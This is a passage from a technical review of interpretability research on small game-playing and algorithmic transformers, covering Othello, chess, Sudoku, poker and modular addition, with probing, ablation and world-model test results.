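When Lin and colleagues ablated pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, and the other squares barely changed. Because this effect is small, other components must be promoting the same moves. Ablating pattern neurons in the last layer raised the move's probability by 15%. Lin and colleagues suspect that this layer lowers scores so that all legal moves end up about equally probable. They also found neurons that fire according to the move number, regardless of the moves played. These could support a shortcut, since corners are never legal in the first few moves and are more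 often legal near the end, but how the network uses them is unclear.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They used decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether E2 is mine or whether the last move flipped D3. Trees with at most four questions in a row, fitted on 6,000 games, explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

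Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, across several layers at a time, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

They also tested whether the trees identify the right neurons for a particular pattern. For each playable square they chose two patterns that make it legal, say one along a diagonal and one along a row. They then set to zero the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one of the two. The model's probability for the square fell by 0.057 on average in positions with only the targeted pattern, compared with 0.031 in positions with only the other. Excluding the twelve squares around the centre, where the method worked less well, the probability fell below a hundredth of its original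 value in 7.7% of positions with only the targeted pattern and 0.76% of positions with only the other.

So the ablations affected the right moves but did not disable them. In about two thirds of the targeted positions, the square kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they have not found. Some of the neurons they missed may follow rules too long for the trees. A pattern that traps three discs has five conditions (an empty square, three enemy discs and a friendly one), which a tree of depth four cannot express.

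### Copying colours forward

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) found that part of the way the model passes colour information to its later layers does not look like a list of special cases. Most attention heads attend either to the current player's past moves or to the opponent's, as earlier work had found. Maar also found that their attention weights vary little from game to game and mostly shrink with distance.

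Maar proposes that these heads copy each disc's colour from the network's representations of the board at earlier moves. A copied colour counts most when it comes from a move that flipped the disc. Heads that attend to the opponent's turns have to swap the labels, since a disc that was "mine" on the opponent's turn is "yours" now. Together, the heads take a weighted vote over roughly the last ten moves, which can correct mistakes. In one example, the network represented D3 as "yours" at position 19. The attention heads in layer 1 changed this to "mine", apparently because the representation at position 16 marked D3 as just flipped. An MLP neuron then applied the latest move, which flipped the disc again, and set D3 to "yours".

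To measure how much this explains, Maar kept only the parts of the residual stream that represent "mine", "yours" and "flipped", plus the stream's average, across 64,000 games. The attention layers' output then gave the same probe reading as the real output on 81.8% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Guessing between the two colours would give 50%. Maar calls the account a rough approximation.

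Maar also expected the MLPs to flip discs with neurons that each handle one case, defined by an end disc, a direction and a number of discs to flip. Many neurons seemed to fit. But when Maar froze every neuron except those assigned to the cases at hand, the flips matched the real ones no better than with all neurons frozen, except in the later layers, where the experiment left many neurons running. Maar reads this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but tested only one type of rule and could not exclude a bug. The result also fits a messier version of the heuristics account, in which several neurons with overlapping, partly reliable rules share each flip, as with A4. Keeping only the neurons that match a clean definition would then break the flip.

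### What eight layers allow

These findings do not necessarily show that the network learned the game badly, because its architecture limits how it can compute the board. A person replaying a game updates the board up to 60 times, each time from the board before. Othello-GPT has eight layers and processes all the moves in parallel, and at any layer a position can draw only on what earlier positions computed in lower layers. The finished board after move 19 exists only from the middle layers on, so it comes too late to help with the same layers' work on move 20. A single component therefore cannot work out every flip from the finished board before it, because it would need its own past output as input.

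The network therefore has to build each board from unfinished ones, which are sets of guesses that later layers correct. Both the A4 rule and Maar's weighted vote fit that description, and a fixed set of local checks may be close to the best this architecture can do.

The theory of circuits offers a way to make the dispute more precise. A circuit that adds two numbers in a few parallel steps looks like a mass of local checks, but it counts as an algorithm rather than a set of rules of thumb because a short program can generate the circuit for numbers of any size. The legality patterns pass a similar test, since one short recipe lists them all. The rules that fill in the colours might not pass it. The rule for A4 looks irregular, though one example is not enough to judge by.

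The limit on depth does not rule out a neater method. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, cite a proof that shallow transformers can in principle represent any finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. Othello is such a machine, with each possible board as a state. But it has so many states that a network built this way might have to be impractically wide.

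Lin and colleagues warned that a network with 25 million parameters seems much too large for its task, which gives it room to memorise many rules. A smaller network might have to learn something more general, or pack its features together as language models seem to. The four-layer, one-head network of Hazineh and colleagues, which used its internal board much like the full-sized one, would be a natural one to test for this.

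### Two orders of moves, one board

Researchers can also test whether the network behaves as if it kept a board, without examining its mechanism. Vafa and colleagues start from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in automata theory. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, exactly the same continuations must be legal after both. If they lead to different boards, some continuation, which may be many moves long, must be legal after one and illegal after the other.

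A model can therefore pass a test of next-move legality without any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives all seven columns equal probability would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tests the original Othello networks, one trained on random games and one on championship games. The first test takes pairs of openings that lead to the same board and draws 30 complete continuations from the network after one of them. A pair fails if any move in these continuations has a probability below 1% after the other opening. Compression precision is the share of pairs that pass. The second test takes pairs of openings that lead to different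 boards. It compares the continuations that the rules allow from one board but not the other with those that the network allows from one but not the other. In this test, precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

| Network | Same board: compression precision | Different boards: precision | Different boards: recall |
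|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games passes the test almost perfectly. This is strong evidence, obtained without examining the network's internals, that its predictions depend on the board and hardly at all on the order of the moves.

The championship network's score of zero overstates the contrast. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so a network trained on their games gives those moves low probabilities, and some will lie near the 1% threshold. A pair of openings fails if even one move is above the threshold after one opening and below it after the other. In a second experiment, which does not have this problem, Vafa and colleagues let each network play and sometimes replaced its move with another legal one. When they replaced 10% of moves, the championship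 network completed only 5% of its games without an illegal move, while the network trained on random games completed 97%. Even when the replacement was always the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, the network trained on random games completed at least 96% of its games without an illegal move.

The same paper found a similar contrast in transformers trained on taxi routes between Manhattan intersections. They chose valid turns nearly 100% of the time, but those trained on shortest paths scored at most 0.10 for compression and 0.24 for distinction recall, while one trained on random walks scored 0.50 and 1.00 respectively. Random behaviour reaches situations that purposeful behaviour avoids, and a network trained on it has to handle those situations correctly to predict well. Much of Othello-GPT's good score on these tests may come from training data that covers an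 unusually wide range of situations.

### Learning something new from the board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that has learned to predict moves then uses the board to learn something else. Their inductive bias probe fine-tunes the network (trains it further) on a small new dataset and examines how it generalizes to inputs it has not seen. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others.

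They gave every board a label of 0 or 1 by coin toss and drew 100 labelled move sequences. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on these, and repeated the procedure with 100 different datasets. Let *m* be a fine-tuned copy, φ(*x*) the board that the sequence *x* leads to, and *P* the probability over datasets and pairs of sequences. Then

R-IB = *P*( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) given that φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′) )

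D-IB = 1 − *P*( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) given that φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′) )

R-IB (respecting state) is high if the network gives the same output for sequences that lead to the same board. D-IB (distinguishing state) is high if the network does not systematically give the same output for different boards. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested a transformer, two older recurrent designs that read one move at a time (RNN and LSTM), and two newer designs that carry a running state (Mamba and Mamba-2). For comparison, they also fine-tuned randomly initialised networks in the same way.

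| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained on Othello | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Learning Othello did not improve the transformer's first score and lowered its second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these models do not use the board as their basis for learning new tasks.

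They found similar weaknesses in a much simpler world, a line of up to five positions on which an agent steps left, steps right or stays put. Illegal steps never occur in the data, so the position is one plus the number of right steps minus the number of left steps. All the models predicted legal steps 100% of the time. On five positions the pretrained transformer scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, while the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores fell as the number of positions grew, and the transformer consistently scored lowest.

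In their best-known experiment, they trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit these predictions found a different, nonsensical law in each of five samples of solar systems, for instance *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The same program recovered the correct law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions.

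One objection is that a small planet's mass has practically no effect on its own orbit, so the transformer could not infer that mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and by giving the fine-tuned model two correct values for each test trajectory. The results were still poor, with an inferred force of *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

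Vafa and colleagues propose that Othello models group boards with the same legal next moves instead of relying on the board itself. In support, they fine-tuned Mamba models to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true boards. Some of these matches will happen by chance, because a wrong disc often changes no legal move. Errors in the predicted boards are also weaker evidence against a board representation than they may seem, because a probe that reads 99.6% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about 77% of the time if its errors were independent.

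They also split D-IB into two parts. In one set of runs, the transformer scored 0.445 on pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.594 on pairs with different ones, as the proposal predicts. The LSTM's scores were almost the same, at 0.447 and 0.448. But the transformer scored 0.593 on all pairs in those runs, almost the same as on pairs with different legal moves. Pairs with the same legal moves must therefore be very rare in the test, so grouping them cannot explain why the overall score is so far below 1.

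### How much the inductive bias probe shows

The rules that Lin and colleagues describe in the 2024 heuristics report compute the board and then use it to find the legal moves, so a network that uses these rules relies on its board. Vafa and colleagues, however, cite the report as support for their view that the Othello model relies on heuristics rather than on the board.

Poor training is also an unlikely explanation for what Vafa and colleagues found. They state in their main text that every model's top move was legal about 90% of the time, whereas Garg measured 99.94% for the original Othello-GPT. In one version of their appendix, all five architectures score between 89% and 91.5%, with the transformer at 91.5%. It would be odd if five such different designs had all learned the game equally badly, so the cause may well be how the test counted legal moves. The December 2025 revision supports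 this because its appendix gives 99.9% for the transformer, although the figure in the main text is still 90%.

A more serious limitation of fine-tuning on coin-toss labels is that two boards that differ by a single disc are as likely to have different labels as two boards with nothing in common. A network that represents the board well will probably give similar answers for similar boards after seeing 100 examples, which worsens its D-IB score. This may be why the untrained networks did better on D-IB. R-IB is a fairer test, since the same board should always get the same answer. The transformer's R-IB of 0.70 suggests that the fine-tuned copies also respond to the order of the moves, which the activations encode along with the board. Under the 2025 definition, the board is causal but not causally complete.

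The scores also cover only a small part of the play possible in the first ten moves. Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same moves in different orders and end on the same board. They chose these because, with randomly drawn games, a network could have done well merely by checking whether two sequences contain the same moves.

When the new task depends on the board in a more natural way, learning Othello first does help. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to predict which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more on the edge.

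| Task | Transformer, untrained | Transformer, pretrained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 79.8% | 88.9% |
| Top half or bottom half | 88.0% | 92.4% |
| Edge squares | 96.8% | 98.3% |

All five architectures improved on all three tasks. Vafa and colleagues write that models with better inductive bias scores transfer better to such tasks. They summarise each model by the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 without giving the sign. The correlation with accuracy, calculated from their tables, is negative, so in Othello the probe tends to give better scores to networks that transfer worse. For example, the untrained transformer has a ratio of 4.5 and the pretrained one 1.9, but the pretrained one is better at every task.

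None of this changes the result for the planetary model, where force is a simple and natural function of the true state and the transformer still failed to learn it. That is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning a reusable model of what produced the data. The evidence is weaker for Othello. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, a lay account of the work, overstates it by reporting that the models do badly at inferring the arrangement of the pieces. Linear probes recover that arrangement almost perfectly, and Chawla and colleagues decoded and edited it again in newly trained networks in 2026. Cao and colleagues use the original network's activations to detect rule violations.

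### Squares that do not matter yet

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, examined whether the models favour whatever determines the next legal moves. In any position, some squares could change colour without changing which moves are legal. A network that learned only what helps with its next prediction would not need to represent those squares. Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on random games and compared linear probes for the two kinds of square. Probes for squares that affect the next legal moves did better at every layer, and the gap grew with depth, but probes for the other squares still performed well above chance.

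To find out why, Rofin and colleagues split the training signal for the activations at a given position into three parts. The direct part comes from the prediction of the next move. The pre-cached part comes from predictions of later moves, which use attention to read the activations at this position. The shared part comes from all the remaining paths, which affect this position because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. They then retrained the network from the same random start on the same data and measured, at every step, how far each part moved the activations towards the final network's representation of a square.

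| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-cached | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Shared | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

These are 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes zero means the part had no clear effect. The direct signal teaches the network to track only the squares that matter for the next move. The network learns to track the others because they matter for later moves, and because the weights that track a disc when it matters are also applied when it does not.

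## Chess and other games with more complicated rules

Othello discs differ only in who owns them, and they never leave their squares. Chess pieces move, and each player has six kinds, so a square can be in 13 states (including empty) rather than three. Each kind of piece has its own way of moving, and some rules depend on earlier moves as well as the current position. For example, a king can castle (a special joint move with a rook) only if neither piece has moved before. A move's legality can also depend on pieces elsewhere on the board, because no move may leave the player's own king open to capture.

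Unlike random Othello games, the millions of recorded human chess games come from players of very different strength, so a network can predict moves better if it estimates how strong the players are. Engineers also train chess networks to win, which requires more than making legal moves.

### Asking a network where the bishop can go

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), which inspired the Othello experiments, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 real games and tested it without probes. They wrote each move as two squares, so "f1b5" means that the piece on f1 moves to b5. To test the network, they gave it the moves of a game so far followed by a single square, such as f1, and took its next token as the predicted destination of the piece on that square. If a white bishop stands on f1 and the network predicts g1, it is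 tracking the wrong piece on f1, because bishops move only diagonally. If it predicts g2, where White has a pawn, it has lost track of the pawn.

The network trained on 200,000 games predicted a legal destination square in 97.7% of 1,000 test positions when the prompt named the piece that the player had moved, and in 91.9% when the prompt named another piece that could legally move. Real games contain only moves that players chose, and the other piece often had no sensible move.

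The network first learned how each type of piece moves. After training on 15,000 games, it made 168 predictions that were impossible for the type of piece on the square. After 200,000 games, it made one. Moves through a blocking piece fell only from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king under attack from 40 to 12. To avoid these last two kinds of error, the network has to combine the positions of several pieces.

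Tracking pieces is fairly easy in this notation. Apart from a few special moves, you can update the board by moving whatever is on the first square to the second, without knowing how any piece moves. Updating an Othello board requires applying the rule for flipping discs.

### The board and the player in game text

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The games were written in standard chess notation, in which "Nf3" moves a knight to f3 without specifying which knight. The networks read and predict one character at a time, so they also have to spell the moves. The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% (counting draws as half a win) against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which has an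 Elo rating of about 1300. Elo ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest.

Linear probes classified the state of each square with 99.6% accuracy in the 16-layer network, compared with 74.7% in an untrained copy. Karvonen fitted separate probes for White's and Black's moves, so the player to move is fixed for each probe, which avoids the mine/yours problem from Othello.

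To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the input moves unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, mostly because the network still moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal, and about 98% were when Karvonen searched for the best edit strength for each position. The edits were less clean than in Othello. For example, deleting one pawn made the probe's reading of the other pawns less distinct.

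The network also represents how good the players are. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and used the difference as a "skill" direction. In normal games, adding this direction to the activations raised the 16-layer network's score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%. When games began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%.

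The network probably plays badly after random openings because they look like beginners' play, which it imitates. The skill probe classified 99.4% of games with such openings as low-skill. A network trained to predict human moves can therefore play badly in strange positions even when it represents the board correctly.

The Maia-3 chess networks take a player's skill rating as an input. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained them to predict the moves of human players at a given rating, and the largest predicts 57.1% of moves correctly. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the rating input from 700 to 2500 in an eight-layer version without changing any weights. At each setting, Litman ablated every attention head in turn and calculated the heads' average layer, weighted by how much each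 ablation changed a move's logit. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper. For forks by other pieces it moved by about half a layer, and even for quiet moves it shifted somewhat. These shifts are modest, but they mean that a mechanism found at one skill setting may be partly in different layers at another.

### Human games and random play

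In Othello, the internal board was much easier to find and edit in networks trained on random games than in networks trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the human Othello dataset, with about 133,000 games, was too small. The chess networks had 120 times as many games, and their success shows that training on human games can produce a linear representation of the board that the network uses. It doesn't show that the network can track the board in positions that people rarely reach.

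In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million human games to output the complete state of the game after every move. The state consists of 75 labels: the 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling rights, two labels for en passant captures, and move counters. A position counts as correct only if all 75 labels are. Because the networks are given the true board during training, the benchmark measures what an architecture can learn to track, not what it would represent if trained only to predict moves.

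They compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, which update a running state with each move. The table gives the percentage of positions that the transformer and one recurrent network, Mamba-3, got entirely right in human games and in games of random legal moves.

| Parameters | Transformer, human | Mamba-3, human | Transformer, random | Mamba-3, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 3 million | 26.69 | 51.97 | 2.63 | 5.66 |
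| about 8 million | 74.44 | 98.13 | 8.58 | 33.31 |
| 18–21 million | 99.86 | 99.94 | 59.45 | 68.78 |
| 37–43 million | 99.96 | 99.99 | 72.93 | 81.13 |

The largest networks are nearly perfect on human games, and their scores there are indistinguishable. Their scores on random games still differ, but most of their errors there come from the games' length. The random games last about 328 moves on average, counting both players' moves, against 69 for the human games. When Walker and Lyons cut the random games to human lengths, the four largest networks got between 96.6% and 99.0% of positions right. Some errors in the long games may not involve the pieces, since one wrong move counter makes the whole position count as wrong, and the counters reach values rarely seen in human games.

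Error rates still differ between human and random games of the same length. The largest version of Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, made errors in 0.04% of positions in human games and 1.29% in random games. Every move token in the random games also occurs in training, so unfamiliar tokens can't explain the difference. None of these studies trained a chess network on random games, so nobody has yet made the direct comparison that exists for Othello.

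The transformer's weakness at small sizes, where the networks have only one or two layers, fits the depth limit discussed for Othello-GPT, which does not apply to recurrent networks. But recurrence alone isn't enough to do well. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, did worse than the transformer in the tests by Toshniwal and colleagues, and recurrent networks with simpler update rules generally did worse on random play in the 2026 benchmark.

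### Networks trained to win

The rules of Othello determine which moves Othello-GPT should predict. A network trained to win at chess has to find good moves, but in most positions nobody knows the best move or the right way to find it. Researchers therefore have less ground truth to compare the network against, and they mostly rely on puzzles with a single winning line. They know the answers to these puzzles, but not how a network should reach them.

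Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network learned to match the moves that such a search favoured. It receives the current board directly, with one token per square, so it doesn't have to track the position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network looks ahead without the search or only recognises promising patterns. The version studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess without search. Its makers built it to win games rather than for research, so it isn't strictly a toy model.

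Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker Leela network does not. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of first move, even though no piece has moved there yet.

They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they looked for a small change to the board that strongly affected the network's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They ran the network on the original puzzle and replaced its activations on one square, at one layer, with those from the altered board. At layer 10, doing this on the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to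 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 less relevant squares reduced them by only 0.55.

One attention head often carries information from the third move's target square back to the first move's target square. Setting only the weight for that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads have attention patterns that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from attending to the third move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

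They also built a probe modelled on the first of these heads. It scores each square *y* as a possible target of the third move by

*h*(*y*)ᵀ *U*ᵀ *V* *h*(*t*) + *c*,

where *h* gives the activations on a square, *t* is the target of the first move, and *U*, *V* and *c* are learned. After layer 12 it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

Together, these results are good evidence of look-ahead, but mainly in one kind of position. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the reply landed on a different square. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a search algorithm would.

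A network can find the right line and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the same network's activations after each layer into a choice of move, as if the remaining layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. With 15 layers, some of those moves could be right by luck. But the signs of look-ahead were also present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker, and the network's estimate of who will win favoured the correct move in 97.0% of them.

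Most of the solutions were aggressive, and 87.3% involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers increasingly favour safe play, and that the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles when its activations were steered against this preference. This supports their view that a learned preference for safety overrides the look-ahead, but less strongly than it may appear, because almost any push towards aggression should help on puzzles with aggressive solutions.

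In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to break down the whole computation of a newer Leela network. For each attention layer and MLP, they trained a sparse replacement that predicts the layer's output from its input. Like an SAE, each replacement uses only a few features from a large dictionary, here 30 of 16,384 per square. For a given move, they removed each active feature in turn, kept those that most affected the move's probability, and linked two features if removing one changed the other. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

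Their main example is a position in which White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can checkmate by capturing on h7. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture, although it solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. Copying that feature's activation onto h7, as if a rook defended it, reduced the probability of the mating move to 9.3%. Removing the feature that marks White's own pawn on g2 raised it to 90.6%, almost the same as deleting the pawn from the board (91.7%), although the pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate. The experiments therefore identify a cause of the mistake, but the explanation that Lin, Jin and colleagues offer, that the network gives too much weight to defence, relies partly on interventions that changed probabilities by only a few percentage points.

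They also compared the pathways for the network's top two moves. The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. They conclude that the network evaluates candidate moves in parallel. Some of this separation comes from the architecture, which computes each move's logit from that move's starting and target squares.

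Without ground truth, it is hard to check what the features mean. They wrote rules for some of the features and measured how well each feature matched its rule. The feature for the pawns of the player to move matched perfectly. When a feature described as marking checkmate threats by the enemy queen was active, its rule held 67% of the time, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases the rule covers. The feature may be unreliable, or it may track something more specific than the rule describes, and chess has no official list of tactical concepts that could settle which. The replacements also explain as little as about 60% of the variation in some layers' outputs.

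### Sudoku: rows, columns and boxes

In Othello and chess, probes recovered the state of the board square by square. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) reports a different arrangement in an eight-layer transformer trained on the steps of a program that solves Sudoku puzzles. In Sudoku, the player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The network completed 97.5% of unseen puzzles correctly.

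Linear probes for the digit in each cell, applied after the network had read the starting clues, peaked at about 80% accuracy. Probes that asked whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. So were probes for which digits a cell could still take. These follow from the row, column and box facts by simple addition. If *p* is 1 when a digit is present and 0 when it is absent, the digit can go in an empty cell exactly when

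*p*(row) + *p*(column) + *p*(box) = 0.

These facts do not determine the grid, because a 5 can be in a cell's row, column and box without being in the cell itself.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether the network uses its representation of which digits are already in a cell's row, column and box. In 300 Sudoku positions, they changed the activations to represent the digit the network was about to place as already present in all three. The network's top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

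This information is easier to compute than Othello's board. The clues never change, so a count of the tokens seen so far gives the digits in each row, and the representation would fail the "learned" condition in the 2025 definition of a world model. More interestingly, the network represents the facts that the rules use more cleanly than the grid itself. Lack of room may be part of the reason, since the residual stream has 576 dimensions, and there are 243 such facts but 729 possible pairings of a cell with a digit.

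### Poker: hidden cards

Perfect tracking can recover the whole state in Othello, chess and Sudoku, but a poker player can't see the opponents' cards, so the best summary is a probability for each possible hand. These probabilities are the belief state. The ideal prediction is an average over the possible hands, weighted by their probabilities, just as it was an average over two games for the ambiguous Othello openings. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of a belief state in a GPT-2-style network trained on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine private and shared cards.

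Linear probes identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and nonlinear probes with 98%. The type depends only on cards that appear in the text, so a nonlinear probe could be combining the cards itself. Another probe estimated the player's chance of winning given only their private cards. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated chances, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

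Both kinds of information were strongest in the earliest layers and faded later, whereas information about the board in Othello-GPT became clearer through most of the network. This suggests that the probes may be detecting the cards more than any belief the network has computed. A belief state also contains more than the chance of winning, which is a single number. It assigns a probability to every hand the opponents might hold, and these probabilities should change with each bet. Kamel and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated players may be too simple and that rare hands, such as flushes, appeared too seldom to probe. Testing for a full belief state requires a process simple enough that researchers can calculate the correct probabilities exactly, as they can for small hidden Markov processes.

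## Modular addition: the trigonometric algorithm and delayed generalisation

Addition modulo *P* keeps only the remainder after dividing by *P*. On a clock face, where *P* = 12, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers usually choose a prime such as 97 or 113, which makes the whole task a table of *P* × *P* sums small enough to list in full. A few lines of school trigonometry describe how a trained network computes these sums, whereas nobody has a short description of everything that Othello-GPT or the chess networks do between input and output. Researchers have used modular addition to study how a network learns as well as what it learns.

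### Fitting first, generalising later

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to complete tables like this one. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest.

In the best-known run from "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It answered almost all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it stayed close to chance until about step 100,000 and needed almost a million steps to get nearly everything right. The paper called this delayed success grokking. It is surprising because a network that already answers its training questions correctly seems to have nothing left to learn.

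The delay depends heavily on the share of the table used for training. For one harder operation, when that share was around 25 to 30%, removing one more percentage point of the table lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With much larger shares, accuracy on the training and test questions rose more or less together. Weight decay more than halved the data that the network needed, compared with most other changes to training. Power and colleagues left it out of the million-step run, and allowed ten times their usual number of steps, to show how late generalisation can begin. The network never generalised on some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, even with 95% of the table.

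### Adding by rotating

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They used *P* = 113, which gives 12,769 possible questions, and trained on 30% of them. Their one-layer transformer has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads three tokens (*a*, *b* and an equals sign) and answers at the equals sign. They set weight decay to 1 and used all the training questions at every step, so each step is one epoch. The network soon got all its training questions right, but generalised to the other 70% only around epoch 10,000.

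The method places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, with *a* at angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/*P*, *P* = 113 and the whole number *k* is the frequency. With *k* = 1, consecutive numbers are one 113th of a turn apart, and with *k* = 14 they are fourteen 113ths apart. Adding the angles of *a* and *b* gives the angle of *a* + *b*. Because a full turn leads back to the start, this is also the angle of the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113.

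The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*w*ₖ*a*) and sin(*w*ₖ*a*) for a handful of frequencies, and does the same for *b*. The attention and MLP layers then combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) + cos(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

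Finally, the output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) cos(*w*ₖ*c*) + sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) sin(*w*ₖ*c*)

The logit of *c* is the sum of these terms over the frequencies, each with its own positive weight αₖ:

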